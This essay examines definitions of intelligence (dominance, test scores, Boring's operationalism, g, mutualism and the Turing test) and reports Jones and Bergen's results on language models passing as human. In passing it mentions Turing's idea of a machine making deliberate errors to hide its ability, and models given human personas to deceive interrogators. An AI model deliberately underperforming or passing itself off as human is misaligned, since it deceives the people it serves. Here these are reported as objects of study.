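# Defining machine intelligence by dominance or by test scores: where the definitions turn circular and what they leave out

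## Two ways to define intelligence, and what makes a definition circular

People arguing about machines often define intelligence in one of two ways, and "a more intelligent machine would defeat us" means something different under each. Under a dominance definition, being more intelligent means being better able to get what one wants, in the extreme case against all rivals. Under a test definition, intelligence is whatever a named test, or set of tests, measures. The psychologist Edwin Boring gave the classic version in 1923. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "superintelligence", an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, leans towards dominance, since getting one's way is presumably one of those domains. Neither kind of definition has won general agreement, and in 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter counted some seventy definitions.

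In the substitution test, we replace the word "intelligence" in a claim with its definition and see whether the speaker is still asserting anything. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book about AI, recommends this test and names it after Taboo, a party game in which players must convey a word without using the obvious clues. It gives the example of an old dispute in which Albert insists that a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound and Barry denies it. Once Albert has to say "vibrations in the air" and Barry "an experience in somebody's head", they no longer disagree.

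Under a dominance definition, the sentence about the machine becomes "a machine better able to defeat us would defeat us". That is a tautology, true because of what its words mean, so no experiment could count against it. It also gives no reason to think that anyone has built such a machine or could build one. Under a test definition, the sentence becomes "a machine that scores higher than we do on this test would defeat us", which may well be false. Researchers could look for evidence by checking how often people with high scores get their way, or what else machines with high scores can do.

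Test definitions also produce a tautology, though a different one. "IQ tests measure intelligence" comes to mean "IQ tests measure what IQ tests measure". In *The concept of intelligence* (2007), the philosopher of education Michael Hand observes that Boring's definition makes it incoherent to deny that IQ tests are valid measures of intelligence, yet many people do deny it and everyone understands them.

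How empty the dominance version is depends on its wording. *Playing Taboo* defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means an agent's ability to achieve its goals in many kinds of environment, divided by the resources it uses. It divides by resources because a gift of ten billion dollars from Bill Gates would greatly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals, but hardly anyone would say the money had made them more intelligent. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, describes a similar case, in which a man who climbs into an immensely strong and precise robot can solve more problems than before, though his mind is the same. Under the efficiency definition, the original sentence becomes "a machine that achieves more per unit of resources than we do would defeat us". This is no longer a tautology, because people might have far more resources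 than the machine, or the machine's goals might not require people to lose anything. Anyone who adopts this definition therefore needs further arguments, about resources and about goals, to show that the machine would defeat us.

### Three faults that go by the name of circularity

Critics call at least three faults "circular": a definition that contains the term it defines, an explanation that repeats what it explains, and an argument that slides between two senses of a word. A definition that avoids the first fault can still lead people into the other two.

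Defining intelligence as "whatever intelligence tests measure" is circular only if the tests are chosen because they measure intelligence. The blog essay *On Intelligence* (2025) calls the definition obviously circular, but "intelligence tests" is a name that can be replaced with a list of specific vocabulary questions, puzzles and a scoring key. Dictionary definitions can be circular less directly, through the other words they use. Chen cites the Cambridge Dictionary, which explains intelligence partly as the ability to "understand", a word that scientists have not defined precisely either. Dominance definitions avoid this problem more easily, because one can describe wanting something and getting it without mentioning intelligence.

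These definitions run into trouble when they are used to explain things. In *The Futility of Intelligence* (2012), a blogger who writes as XiXiDu argued that the word "intelligence" often explains nothing in claims about AI, and suggested deleting it to see what changes. "The AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology" becomes "the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology". XiXiDu thought that the shorter sentence tells the reader just as much, and that the writer could as well have used the word "magic".

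This goes too far, as a commenter on the post showed with the example of a cheetah. "The cheetah won because it was fast" rules out a head start and lazy competitors, even though deeper explanations are available. Likewise, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck. Another commenter asked how anyone could tell skill from luck. If a thousand equally competent generals each fight four even battles, about one in sixteen will win all four by chance, and each of those winners can credit his own genius. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the four victories, such as the general's record in war games or what other generals thought of his tactics.

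Evidence of that kind gives a belief about ability its content. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, examined his belief that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster. He cannot predict any of Kasparov's moves, but he can predict that Kasparov will win, and a loss or a draw would count against his belief. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can be confident of reaching the airport without knowing any of the turns the driver will take. Yudkowsky's prediction is a real one because it rests on Kasparov's earlier games and the knowledge that he wants to win, rather than on the game being predicted.

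So defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals is not circular in itself. The definition becomes empty only when someone uses it to explain or predict success and has no evidence of the ability apart from that same success. "It won because it was intelligent" then means "it won because it was able to win". There is plenty of separate evidence of Kasparov's ability. For a machine that nobody has built and a contest that has never taken place, anyone who makes such a claim has to say where the evidence comes from.

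A shift between two meanings of "intelligent" is harder to notice, because each step looks sound. Someone argues that machines are becoming more intelligent, as their test scores show; that the more intelligent party gets its way; and that machines will therefore get their way. The first premise is true if "intelligent" means scoring well on tests, and the second is true by definition if it means able to get one's way, but no single meaning establishes both. The conclusion needs a further premise, that those who score well on tests get their way, and this is an empirical claim that requires evidence.

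Vinding (2017), in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, found this shift in meaning in a discussion that started from the remark that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. If "intelligence" means cognitive ability, Vinding replied, the remark is false, because a competent head on a body without arms or legs would not get away from the lion. People also have hands, vocal cords, an upright gait and a culture that accumulates tools. If it means the ability to achieve goals, the remark is true but means only that people beat lions because they are able to. Vinding did not deny that differences in IQ matter, but compared a single measure of intelligence to a country's GDP, which predicts a great deal and sums up countless separate things, yet which nobody expects to explode on reaching a certain level. The comparison is a good warning against treating a summary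 number as a cause, but it does not settle whether machine abilities could grow explosively, since that depends on the abilities themselves and not on how one adds them up.

### Operational definitions

"Whatever the tests measure" is an operational definition, which fixes a term by the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927, four years after Boring's article. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman reached pressures in his laboratory nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him, and every known gauge broke, so he had to work out what "pressure" could mean where nobody could measure it. His main example was length, which people measure with a ruler for a table and by timing a beam of light for the distance to the moon. Bridgman thought these were strictly two concepts, but that scientists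 may use one name for both as long as the two procedures give the same numbers wherever both apply.

Such definitions are harmless when the user names the procedure, treats the definition as provisional, and does not assume that the result applies to the everyday meaning of the word. The psychologist Edward Tolman, who worked with rats, defined hunger as time since the last feeding. He never denied that hunger is a feeling, but he needed to keep it constant between experiments, and he could do that with a clock.

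Defining intelligence by a measurement procedure becomes harmful when the word is allowed to mean nothing else. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that on this extreme view nobody can ask whether a measurement method is valid, because it is valid by convention or even by tautology. Psychologists call this the question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the quality it is named after. Adopting such a definition does not remove the question. Ned Block argued in *Fictionalism, Functionalism and Factor Analysis*, a paper from the 1970s, that one can still ask whether the people who accept the new definition use "intelligence" for the same quantity as everybody else.

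Bridgman's rule about shared names applies to machines. Among people, IQ scores correlate with success at school, which is some reason to let the score and the ability share a name. Chen asks the reader to imagine two AI systems, one of which saw material related to the IQ test during training. That system may score higher than the other while being worse at everything else. Developers train current systems on so much text that such exposure is very hard to rule out. If such a system and a person both scored 130 on the same test, Bridgman would have been wary of giving the two scores one name until the system and the person had also performed similarly on other tasks.

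### The thermometer

Physicists once faced a circularity that looks just as bad. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, they had to know the temperature already, which required a thermometer. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three thermometers read 0 at the freezing point and 100 at the boiling point because their makers marked them that way, but they disagree in between. When the mercury thermometer reads 25 degrees, the alcohol one reads 22 and the water one reads 5.

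An operationalist can accept three separate concepts of temperature. A conventionalist picks one liquid as the standard, perhaps the one that makes the laws of heat simplest. A realist, who thinks temperature really exists and at most one of the instruments measures it correctly, must find a way to tell which. In the nineteenth century the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with each other in the same situation, and he rejected the types that failed. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* treats this as a minimum condition for calling anything a measurable quantity, and stresses that Regnault never had a final proof. Chang calls the process epistemic iteration, which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct it.

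In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, Akbay argues that intelligence testing did not develop the way thermometry did. Early thermoscopes responded to both temperature and air pressure. Physicists discovered this, built better instruments, and used them to improve the theory, which then guided the design of the next instruments. Alfred Binet's first intelligence scale also began without a theory, and Binet wanted its scores to match outside judgments such as those of teachers. On Akbay's account, his successors relied too heavily on correlations between test scores and never found a benchmark that was truly independent of the tests. Akbay calls this "degenerate bootstrapping" and notes that the content of the most popular scales has hardly changed in a century. Defenders can reply that the scores predict things people care about, and Akbay grants that they are useful in practice. But school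 success is weak evidence that a test is independent if its makers first tuned it to teachers' opinions. Both fields began with circular reasoning, but intelligence testing lacked the outside correction that improved thermometry.

### Survival of the fittest

Biologists have had to answer the same charge of circularity as defenders of dominance definitions. If "the fittest" are defined as those who survive, then "survival of the fittest" means that the survivors survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fitness notes that the success of Darwin's explanation depends on what "fitness" means.

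The best-known reply, from Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, is that fitness is a disposition, not survival itself, just as salt is soluble even if it never touches water. A fit deer can be killed by a falling tree while a less fit one lives to old age, so whether fitter animals leave more offspring is a question of fact, not of meaning. Someone who defines intelligence as the ability to get one's way can give the same reply. The more able side can lose through bad luck, so it is strictly false that a machine better able to defeat us would defeat us. It follows at most that the machine would probably defeat us.

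Appealing to a machine's ability to win repairs less than it seems to. *Fitness as a Function*, a paper in the philosophy of biology, objects that a propensity to dissolve "hardly explains dissolving" and at best points to an explanation, which for salt lies in the structure of the crystal. Similarly, saying that the machine would win because it has the greater ability to win rules out a fluke and little else. An explanation would have to name the properties that give the machine this ability, such as speed, the number of copies running at once, skill at persuasion, or access to money or weapons. A claim about defeat gets its content from these properties, which researchers can look for in a machine before any contest takes place.

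### Carnap's four standards

A definition can be exact, simple and free of circularity and still be bad, as in "Intelligence is the time a person needs to run 100 metres". The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar confusion over the word "probability" around 1950. He decided that it made no sense to ask which definition was correct, and that people should ask which was a more satisfactory replacement for the vague everyday word. He also found that people were using "probability" for two things, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the frequency of an event in the long run, and that no wider concept covered both. Much of the dispute arose because people had not said which one they meant.

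Carnap proposed four standards:

- *Similarity*: in most cases where people have used the old word, they can use the new concept, though considerable differences are allowable. Zoologists dropped whales from "fish" and were right to.
- *Exactness*: the rules for using the new term are precise enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- *Fruitfulness*: the concept helps scientists to formulate general laws.
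- *Simplicity*: the definition is as simple as the other three standards permit. This one matters least.

Tautologies fail the standard of fruitfulness. "Intelligent agents usually get their way" could be a law that somebody discovers, but not if it is already the definition of intelligence.

In January 2026, Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo applied the four standards to six definitions, looking for one that would allow a fair comparison of people with machines.

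| Intelligence as | In its favour, according to Chen | Against it, according to Chen |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-test score | Precise wording; a long record of usefulness with people | Leaves out infants, animals and anyone who cannot take the test; a machine's score may not carry over to other tasks |
| Solving complex problems | Simple; close to how AI developers use benchmarks | Nobody has an exact measure of "complex"; unclear whether breadth or depth counts for more |
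| Maximizing reward | Simple; productive in AI research | People and machines have no common currency of reward; a laundry robot could dirty clean clothes in order to wash them again |
| Adapting to environments | 56% of the experts in one survey endorsed a version of it | Too broad, since viruses and tardigrades adapt very well; nobody can test every environment |
| Learning efficiency | Looks at the process of learning and not only the results | Children would outrank adults; "learning" differs between people and machines |
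| Predicting the future | Explains a lot; feasible to test | Does not connect predictions with behaviour or benefit |

Some of these verdicts are less secure than others. Chen also marks down learning efficiency because it would rank people far below machines that absorb hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, which contradicts the prevailing view that AI does not far exceed human intelligence. But similarity in Carnap's sense is about how people use a word, while the prevailing view is a belief about machines that may be wrong or become outdated. If we reject definitions because they rank machines above people, we can't use the remaining ones to find out whether machines do rank higher.

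Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions. Adding benefit fills the gap that Chen found in the sixth definition. It also brings back part of the dominance definition, because an agent that benefits more from its predictions to that extent gets more of what it wants. If intelligence meant prediction alone, we would need evidence to tell whether a more intelligent machine would defeat us. Including benefit makes that claim partly true by definition again, at least for a machine that would gain from defeating us.

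## Boring's definition of 1923: intelligence is what the tests test

After the First World War, US Army psychologists reported that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen, which worried many Americans. Boring told them not to worry in a 1923 magazine article, *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, which contains the best-known definition of intelligence by tests. He observed that people differ in how well they do on an intelligence test, and that they keep roughly the same order when they repeat it or take another one. Children's scores rise until the age of about fourteen, on average, and adults' scores hardly change. He concluded that psychologists should begin by defining measurable intelligence as "the capacity to do well in an intelligence test". His next sentence is the famous "Intelligence is what the tests test."

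People who quote that sentence usually leave out the ones that follow. Boring called the definition narrow and offered it as a starting point, to be kept "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". He also wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, because "intelligence" ordinarily means much more. His operational definition was therefore provisional and harmless.

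Under his definition, the army's finding was not alarming. "The average adult has a mental age of fourteen" means only that the average adult does about as well on the tests as the average fourteen-year-old, since scores stop rising at about that age. By the same reasoning, Boring remarked, Americans are a nation of twenty-year-olds in height. He blamed the alarm on psychologists' vocabulary. They called a score a "mental age" and a rise in scores "mental growth", and so equated the "intelligent" with the "mental", as if the tests covered the whole mind. He thought that skill and knowledge presumably go on growing throughout adult life.

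Boring also suggested thinking of intelligence as power in the physicist's sense, the amount of work done in a given time. Critics complained that the tests penalized people who work slowly but accurately. Boring answered that such people drive up the hill in low gear and get to the top later. The army had competent surgeons with low scores, and he took this to mean that they had mastered their profession relatively late. He compared a special ability such as arithmetic to a machine that uses the power, and called it folly "to bet one's fortune on the power, forgetting the machine". Someone with a lot of power in this sense solves test problems quickly, but may have no power over other people and get little of what they want. The likeness to power also came partly from how psychologists built the tests, because any test with a time limit rewards speed.

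Researchers can still make discoveries about intelligence under this definition. For example, "Intelligence hardly grows in adult life" means that adults' scores hardly rise, which researchers can check. Boring sometimes went further than his observations allowed. Because children's ranks change little after the age of five, he wrote that intelligence seems to be "predetermined" by then. But a child might keep the same rank only because they stay in the same sort of home and school. He was more careful about heredity and told readers to wait for more research.

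### The common factor

Boring used correlation to extend the definition. Correlation is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated, 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step, and negative when one falls as the other rises. He wrote that if some capacity correlates 60 percent with the intelligence test, we can think of it as 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent special ability. This is a mistake. Statisticians measure how much people differ by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the share of variance that two measures have in common is the square of their correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, intelligence accounts for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36 percent, of the differences between people in that capacity, and the other 64 percent is separate.

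His main idea survives the correction. Charles Spearman had found in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even in subjects as far apart as Classics, mathematics and music. Mental tests behave in the same way. The correlations in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| | Arithmetic | Number series | Picture puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
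| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Number series | | | 0.30 |

Suppose each score depends on a common factor, which affects all four tests, and a special ability, which affects only that test. Each test has a "loading", which is its correlation with the common factor. If the special abilities are unrelated to each other and to the factor, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the correlations. The square of the vocabulary loading must be 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The other two ways to calculate the square, 0.56 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35 and 0.48 × 0.40 ÷ 0.30, also give 0.64. This agreement is why we can say that a single factor is enough to account for the table. The loadings of the other tests are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. With real data the calculations agree only roughly, and statisticians look for the loadings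 that fit best.

The sum of the four scores correlates 0.87 with the common factor, more than any single test does, because the special abilities partly cancel. Two such batteries, made of different tests with the same loadings, would correlate 0.75 with each other, although no two tests in the table correlate above 0.56. Boring reported that in the tests of his day, too, whole batteries agreed with each other better than the tests within a battery did. He concluded that nobody can test intelligence in a pure form, since it appears only together with some special ability.

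The calculation was based on the assumption of a common factor, and the numbers fitted. This did not show that anything in the mind corresponds to the factor, and other arrangements can produce the same table. The result also depends on how psychologists choose the tests. If they replaced the number series and the picture puzzles with two more tests of words, the factor would become more verbal.

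### Where the tests came from

In 1904 a French government commission decided that no child should be moved from an ordinary school to a special class without an examination, but it did not specify how to examine the child. Binet and Simon (1916), in *The Development of Intelligence in Children*, a translation of their papers from 1905 to 1911, describe how poorly doctors diagnosed children without a common method. One child arrived at an institution with four certificates, each with a different diagnosis.

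Binet's *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) presents a series of short tests in order of difficulty. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In a slightly harder one, the child must tell a piece of chocolate from a block of wood. Binet mainly wanted to measure judgment, which he also called good sense, and he designed some questions to tempt children into absurd answers. He mocked psychologists who invented tests at their desks, comparing them to a man who colonizes Algeria on a map without taking off his dressing gown. He and Simon tried every test on children and discarded many.

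They decided which tests to keep partly by checking them against age. Three-year-olds could not repeat three digits, but all the five-year-olds could. By 1908 the two men had assigned each test to an age. One test asked children what was silly about sentences such as "I have three brothers, Paul, Ernest and myself". Almost all nine-year-olds and most ten-year-olds failed it, but about half of the eleven-year-olds passed, so they assigned it to age eleven. A child's level then depended on the highest age whose tests the child could pass. Age cannot be the only check, however, because height also increases with age, and nobody would include height in an intelligence scale.

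The other check was the opinion of teachers. To find out what was normal at each age, Binet and Simon asked schools to send them only children of average intelligence who were in the right class for their age. In 1911 Binet compared about a hundred pupils' levels on the scale with their standing at school, and found only one pupil who was ahead on one measure and behind on the other. He also asked some forty teachers how often they misjudged a pupil's intelligence. A few admitted to one or two mistakes in a career, others to one in every three pupils. Binet took this disagreement as the best argument for an exact method, although he had relied on teachers' opinions to set the method up. Relying on them was not necessarily absurd, since thermometry also had to start from people's sense of hot and cold.

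Binet claimed less for the scale than many of his successors did. He wrote that it ranks people, which was enough for practical purposes, but that strictly speaking it does not measure intelligence, because one cannot lay intellectual qualities end to end like lengths. In 1908 he and Simon added that their tests missed attention, will and persistence. They saw life as less a conflict of intelligences than "a combat of characters", so they would not have expected the highest scorers always to get their way.

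### Circular or arbitrary

Boring's definition is not circular if it lists particular tests, but the list then looks arbitrary, because we have no reason to include vocabulary and leave out juggling.

When discussing experiments on animals, Boring hinted at how psychologists could admit new tests without consulting a definition. A rat's success in a maze, he wrote, counts as a test of intelligence only if observation shows that it correlates with intelligence as the tests test it. But this rule needs some tests to start from, and it would admit many kinds of mental test, since nearly all of them correlate with one another. The first tests were chosen using Binet's idea of good sense and the opinions of Paris schoolteachers, which drew on the everyday concept of intelligence that Boring wanted to set aside. His definition can replace that concept in a laboratory, but psychologists could not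 have chosen the first tests without it.

This need not matter if later work corrects the starting point. Akbay accuses psychologists of "degenerate bootstrapping", arguing that later work never did correct it because they defined, measured and validated intelligence in a closed loop. Henry Goddard, who brought Binet's scale to America, distrusted it until its results matched what the staff of his institution for "feeble-minded" children already believed. Lewis Terman of Stanford then tested almost 2,300 children, analysed the results of 905, left out the foreign-born, and adjusted the questions until the average child of each age scored 100. In their 1937 revision, he and Maud Merrill judged the new test partly by its agreement with the old one.

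Terman saw that to find out whether intelligence follows a bell curve, he needed a scale with equal units, and that he could make one only by assuming the bell curve. He and Merrill called this "the old problem of lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". Several statements that sound like discoveries about intelligence therefore partly describe decisions by the people who made the test. The average score is 100 because they set it there, and the scores form a bell curve largely because they chose questions that produce one. Men and women score about equally in part because they dropped questions on which one sex did better, which they considered less fair to the other. Another psychologist pointed out in 1942 that a different choice of questions could have produced many other curves.

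David Wechsler, who designed the main rival to Terman's test, complained about this sort of validation. He argued that agreement with an older test matters only to people who already trust that test, and that progress at school was an odd proof because Binet had wanted to replace teachers' judgments. Wechsler then used the same criteria himself. Decades later, Alan Kaufman based a battery on theories of how the brain processes information, and critics objected that it failed to measure the abilities listed in the leading factor theory, which psychologists had derived from tests.

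Akbay thinks that brain research could break the loop but mostly has not. In 1988 Richard Haier found that people with higher scores showed less brain activity while solving puzzles, which suggested that intelligent brains are efficient. A 2013 study found that on harder tasks, high scorers showed more activity in the relevant brain networks. Researchers usually judge such measures by how well they correlate with IQ, so when a measure disagrees with the tests, they fault the measure rather than the tests. They could avoid this by first working out how people solve the problems and then asking which tests call on those processes.

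### What prediction rescues

The obvious reply to Akbay is that test scores carry information about the world outside the tests, which they could not do if the loop were completely closed. Pupils with high scores tend to get better grades and reach higher-status occupations.

Akbay answers that these outcomes are not independent of the tests. School examinations test much the same things as intelligence tests, and occupational status depends heavily on education. Job performance is further removed from the tests, and Akbay cites a correlation of about 0.2 between it and test scores, taken from two books published around 2000. At that correlation, scores account for about 4 percent of the variance in performance. If both follow bell curves, then of two workers picked at random, the one with the higher score is the better worker about 56 percent of the time. An employer who hires thousands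 of people may find that worth having, but it is a poor guide to any one of them. The correlation of 0.2 is on the low side, because supervisors' ratings are unreliable and employers never see how the applicants they rejected would have done. Researchers who correct for these problems get higher estimates, but they disagree about how large the corrections should be.

If a test at eleven forecasts examination results at sixteen, a school learns something new from it, even though the test overlaps with schoolwork. The forecast may work partly because both the test and the examination reward reading, quick written work and familiarity with questions of that type.

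The tests' predictive power therefore shows that Boring's definition isn't empty. Under it, "intelligent people do better at work" means "people who score well on these tests do better at work", an empirical claim supported by a modest correlation. But this doesn't show that the choice of tests is non-arbitrary, or that they deserve the name "intelligence". Parents' income also predicts how children do at school, and nobody calls it a measure of the child's intelligence. A correlation found among people also can't simply be assumed to hold for other kinds of test-taker, and Boring's rule about the rat applies to machines too.

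### Intelligence as an index

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) defend Boring's slogan in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*. They think the definition may be right, provided that the common factor does not cause anything, although they write that psychology students learn early on that it is silly.

On the usual view, the common factor, *g*, is a real property of people that raises or lowers all their scores, much as a fever raises the reading on any thermometer, so any good set of tests detects the same *g*, and a bigger set detects it more precisely. The three psychologists contrast this view with the 2006 mutualism model, in which abilities such as memory, spatial skill and language help one another grow during childhood. For example, a child with a good memory learns words faster, and those words then make other things easier to remember.

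A simplified version shows how this produces correlations without a common cause. Suppose every child has two unrelated natural capacities, one for words and one for numbers, and each ability ends up 0.3 points higher for every point of the other. Among many children, the two finished abilities will correlate at 2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. That is almost exactly the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic in the table above, which a common factor seemed to explain. With several abilities that help one another, factor analysis would produce a *g* even though none of the children has a general ability underlying the others.

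If that is how the correlations arise, a total score is an index. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom compare it to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which is calculated from the share prices of large companies and does not raise those prices. They conclude that looking for a gene or a brain area "for *g*" is pointless, as it would be for health, although components such as working memory may well have a basis in the brain.

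An index has no correct set of weights. Suppose Ann scores 70 on vocabulary and 50 on arithmetic, and Ben scores 55 and 64. With equal weights, Ann averages 60 and Ben 59.5. If arithmetic counts double, Ben leads by 61 to about 57. A believer in *g* would say that one of these results is closer to the truth. On the index view, there is no further fact about which of them is more intelligent, and psychologists should use whichever weights serve their purpose. "Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously" argues that the best test is the one that best predicts success in education, society or work, and that even the number of books a person owns could be included in the total.

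The index view handles the arbitrariness better than Boring did, because it treats the choice as openly arbitrary and requires only that it be useful. It also avoids one of Akbay's complaints, that psychologists mistake a statistical summary for a thing in the head. But an index doesn't explain what it summarizes. If intelligence is an index, "she solved the problem because she is intelligent" is like "share prices rose because the Dow rose". Boring would also have had to give up his idea of intelligence as a power that drives the special abilities, since on the index view there is no such common cause.

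The defence also depends on mutualism, or some other account without a common cause, being true. Mutualism has in its favour that it explains why performance in early childhood is a poor guide to later intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with Boring's belief that intelligence is largely settled at five. But the factor model also fits the correlations, so they can't be used to choose between the two models. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) calls for models of how thinking works and develops that also explain why people differ. Such research might settle the question, and it is close to what Akbay says the field has lacked.

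If psychologists choose and weight tests so that the total score predicts who succeeds in society, then "intelligent people tend to succeed" becomes partly true by design. This moves the test definition closer to a dominance definition, a consequence the defenders do not discuss.

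## Turing's conversation test, and the demand for something behind the behaviour

Boring's tests had a scoring key that psychologists wrote in advance. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for machines that has no key, in which a person talks to the machine and gives a verdict. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with the question of whether machines can think. Settling the meaning of "think" by how people use the word would make the answer depend on something like an opinion poll, which Turing thought absurd, so he replaced the question with one about a game.

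The players are a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator sends them typed questions and must say at the end which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, for example by describing his long hair. The woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Most researchers today use a simpler version, in which a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

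Typing keeps looks and voices out of the contest, and the interrogator may raise any subject. In Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, sets a chess problem and asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum comes after half a minute and is wrong by 100. Turing may have intended the error, because he later says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy did not give it away.

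Turing's standard for passing was the comparison with the man, though people often say that a machine passes if it fools 30 percent of judges. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machine imitation of particular people, points out that the 30 percent figure comes from a forecast. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

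Two years earlier, in a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he had written that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can predict what a machine will do, we are not tempted to call it intelligent, so two people may disagree about the same machine because one of them has worked out its rules. The report ends with a restricted form of the test. A weak chess player plays against either another weak player or a set of written rules that an assistant carries out by hand, and may find it hard to tell which.

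### Definition or evidence

If the 1948 remark were part of a definition, a machine could stop being intelligent without changing, simply because its user had learned how it works. As a remark about how people judge intelligence, it is plausible and doesn't create this problem. So it matters whether Turing meant the game to define intelligence or only to provide evidence of it.

His article gives some support to both readings. He said that the game replaces the old question, which he called too meaningless to deserve discussion. That sounds like an operational definition. But he also considered the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and so do badly at the game. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that we need not worry about it if some machine does play well. So passing is enough to show thought, but failing doesn't show its absence, and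 a definition would have to cover both cases. He also compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Teachers treat a pass as evidence that the pupil understands, not as the understanding itself.

Many later writers did treat the test as a definition, and Block examined the consequences in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). If being intelligent simply means passing, the test is valid by definition, as Boring's was, and an intelligent machine cannot fail through bad luck. Defenders can instead define intelligence as a disposition to pass, much as biologists made fitness a disposition to survive. A machine could then pass by luck without being intelligent. The definition still depends on the judges, who may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a mindless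 one because they are easily fooled. If the judges no longer have to spot the machine and only have to say whether it is as intelligent as an average person, the definition contains the word "intelligent" and is plainly circular.

Block also noted that "intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else. This limits the test's use in arguments about superintelligence. A machine can do no better on the test than pass for a human being, and one that far exceeded people would have to hide the fact. If we define intelligence by the test, "a more intelligent machine would defeat us" becomes roughly "a machine that people more often mistake for a person would defeat us". That is an empirical claim and not very plausible as a general rule, though the ability to pass for a person does give a machine at least one useful means of getting its way.

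### What happened when people played the game

The psychologists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen first reported in 2025 that language models had passed a three-party version of the test. The published version of their report, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026), describes experiments with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator wrote to a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then had to choose which was human. If the interrogators could not tell the difference, the machine would be chosen as the human in about half of the rounds.

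The models received one of two sets of instructions. The short version told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, and it included background such as recent news. The longer version also gave them the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

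| Share of rounds in which the interrogator took the machine for the human | Undergraduates | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

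With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat real people in nearly three-quarters of its rounds. Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment online with fifteen-minute conversations, which contained nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 59 percent of its rounds. LLaMa won 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. The extra time therefore helped people spot ELIZA but did not enable them to spot the language models.

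The score of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, is harder to explain than GPT-4.5's. As Block describes it, ELIZA looks for keywords, ranks them by importance, and answers with a stock phrase. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", "father" outranks "everybody", and ELIZA may ask what else comes to mind when the person thinks of their father. Nobody thinks this is intelligence. Yet ELIZA did as well as GPT-4o, a language model that can write essays and computer programs. It won 27 percent of its rounds among the online participants, so it would have come close to passing if the pass mark were 30 percent.

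Gullibility is only part of the explanation. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be the human because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI system. They were misled by what they knew about modern chatbots. Only 12 percent of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, of the sort Turing imagined, while 61 percent included small talk. Interrogators who chose a witness as the human because of something the witness did not know were among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and departs from their idea of a machine. This explains how a machine can seem more human than people do, which would be impossible if interrogators were detecting humanity itself.

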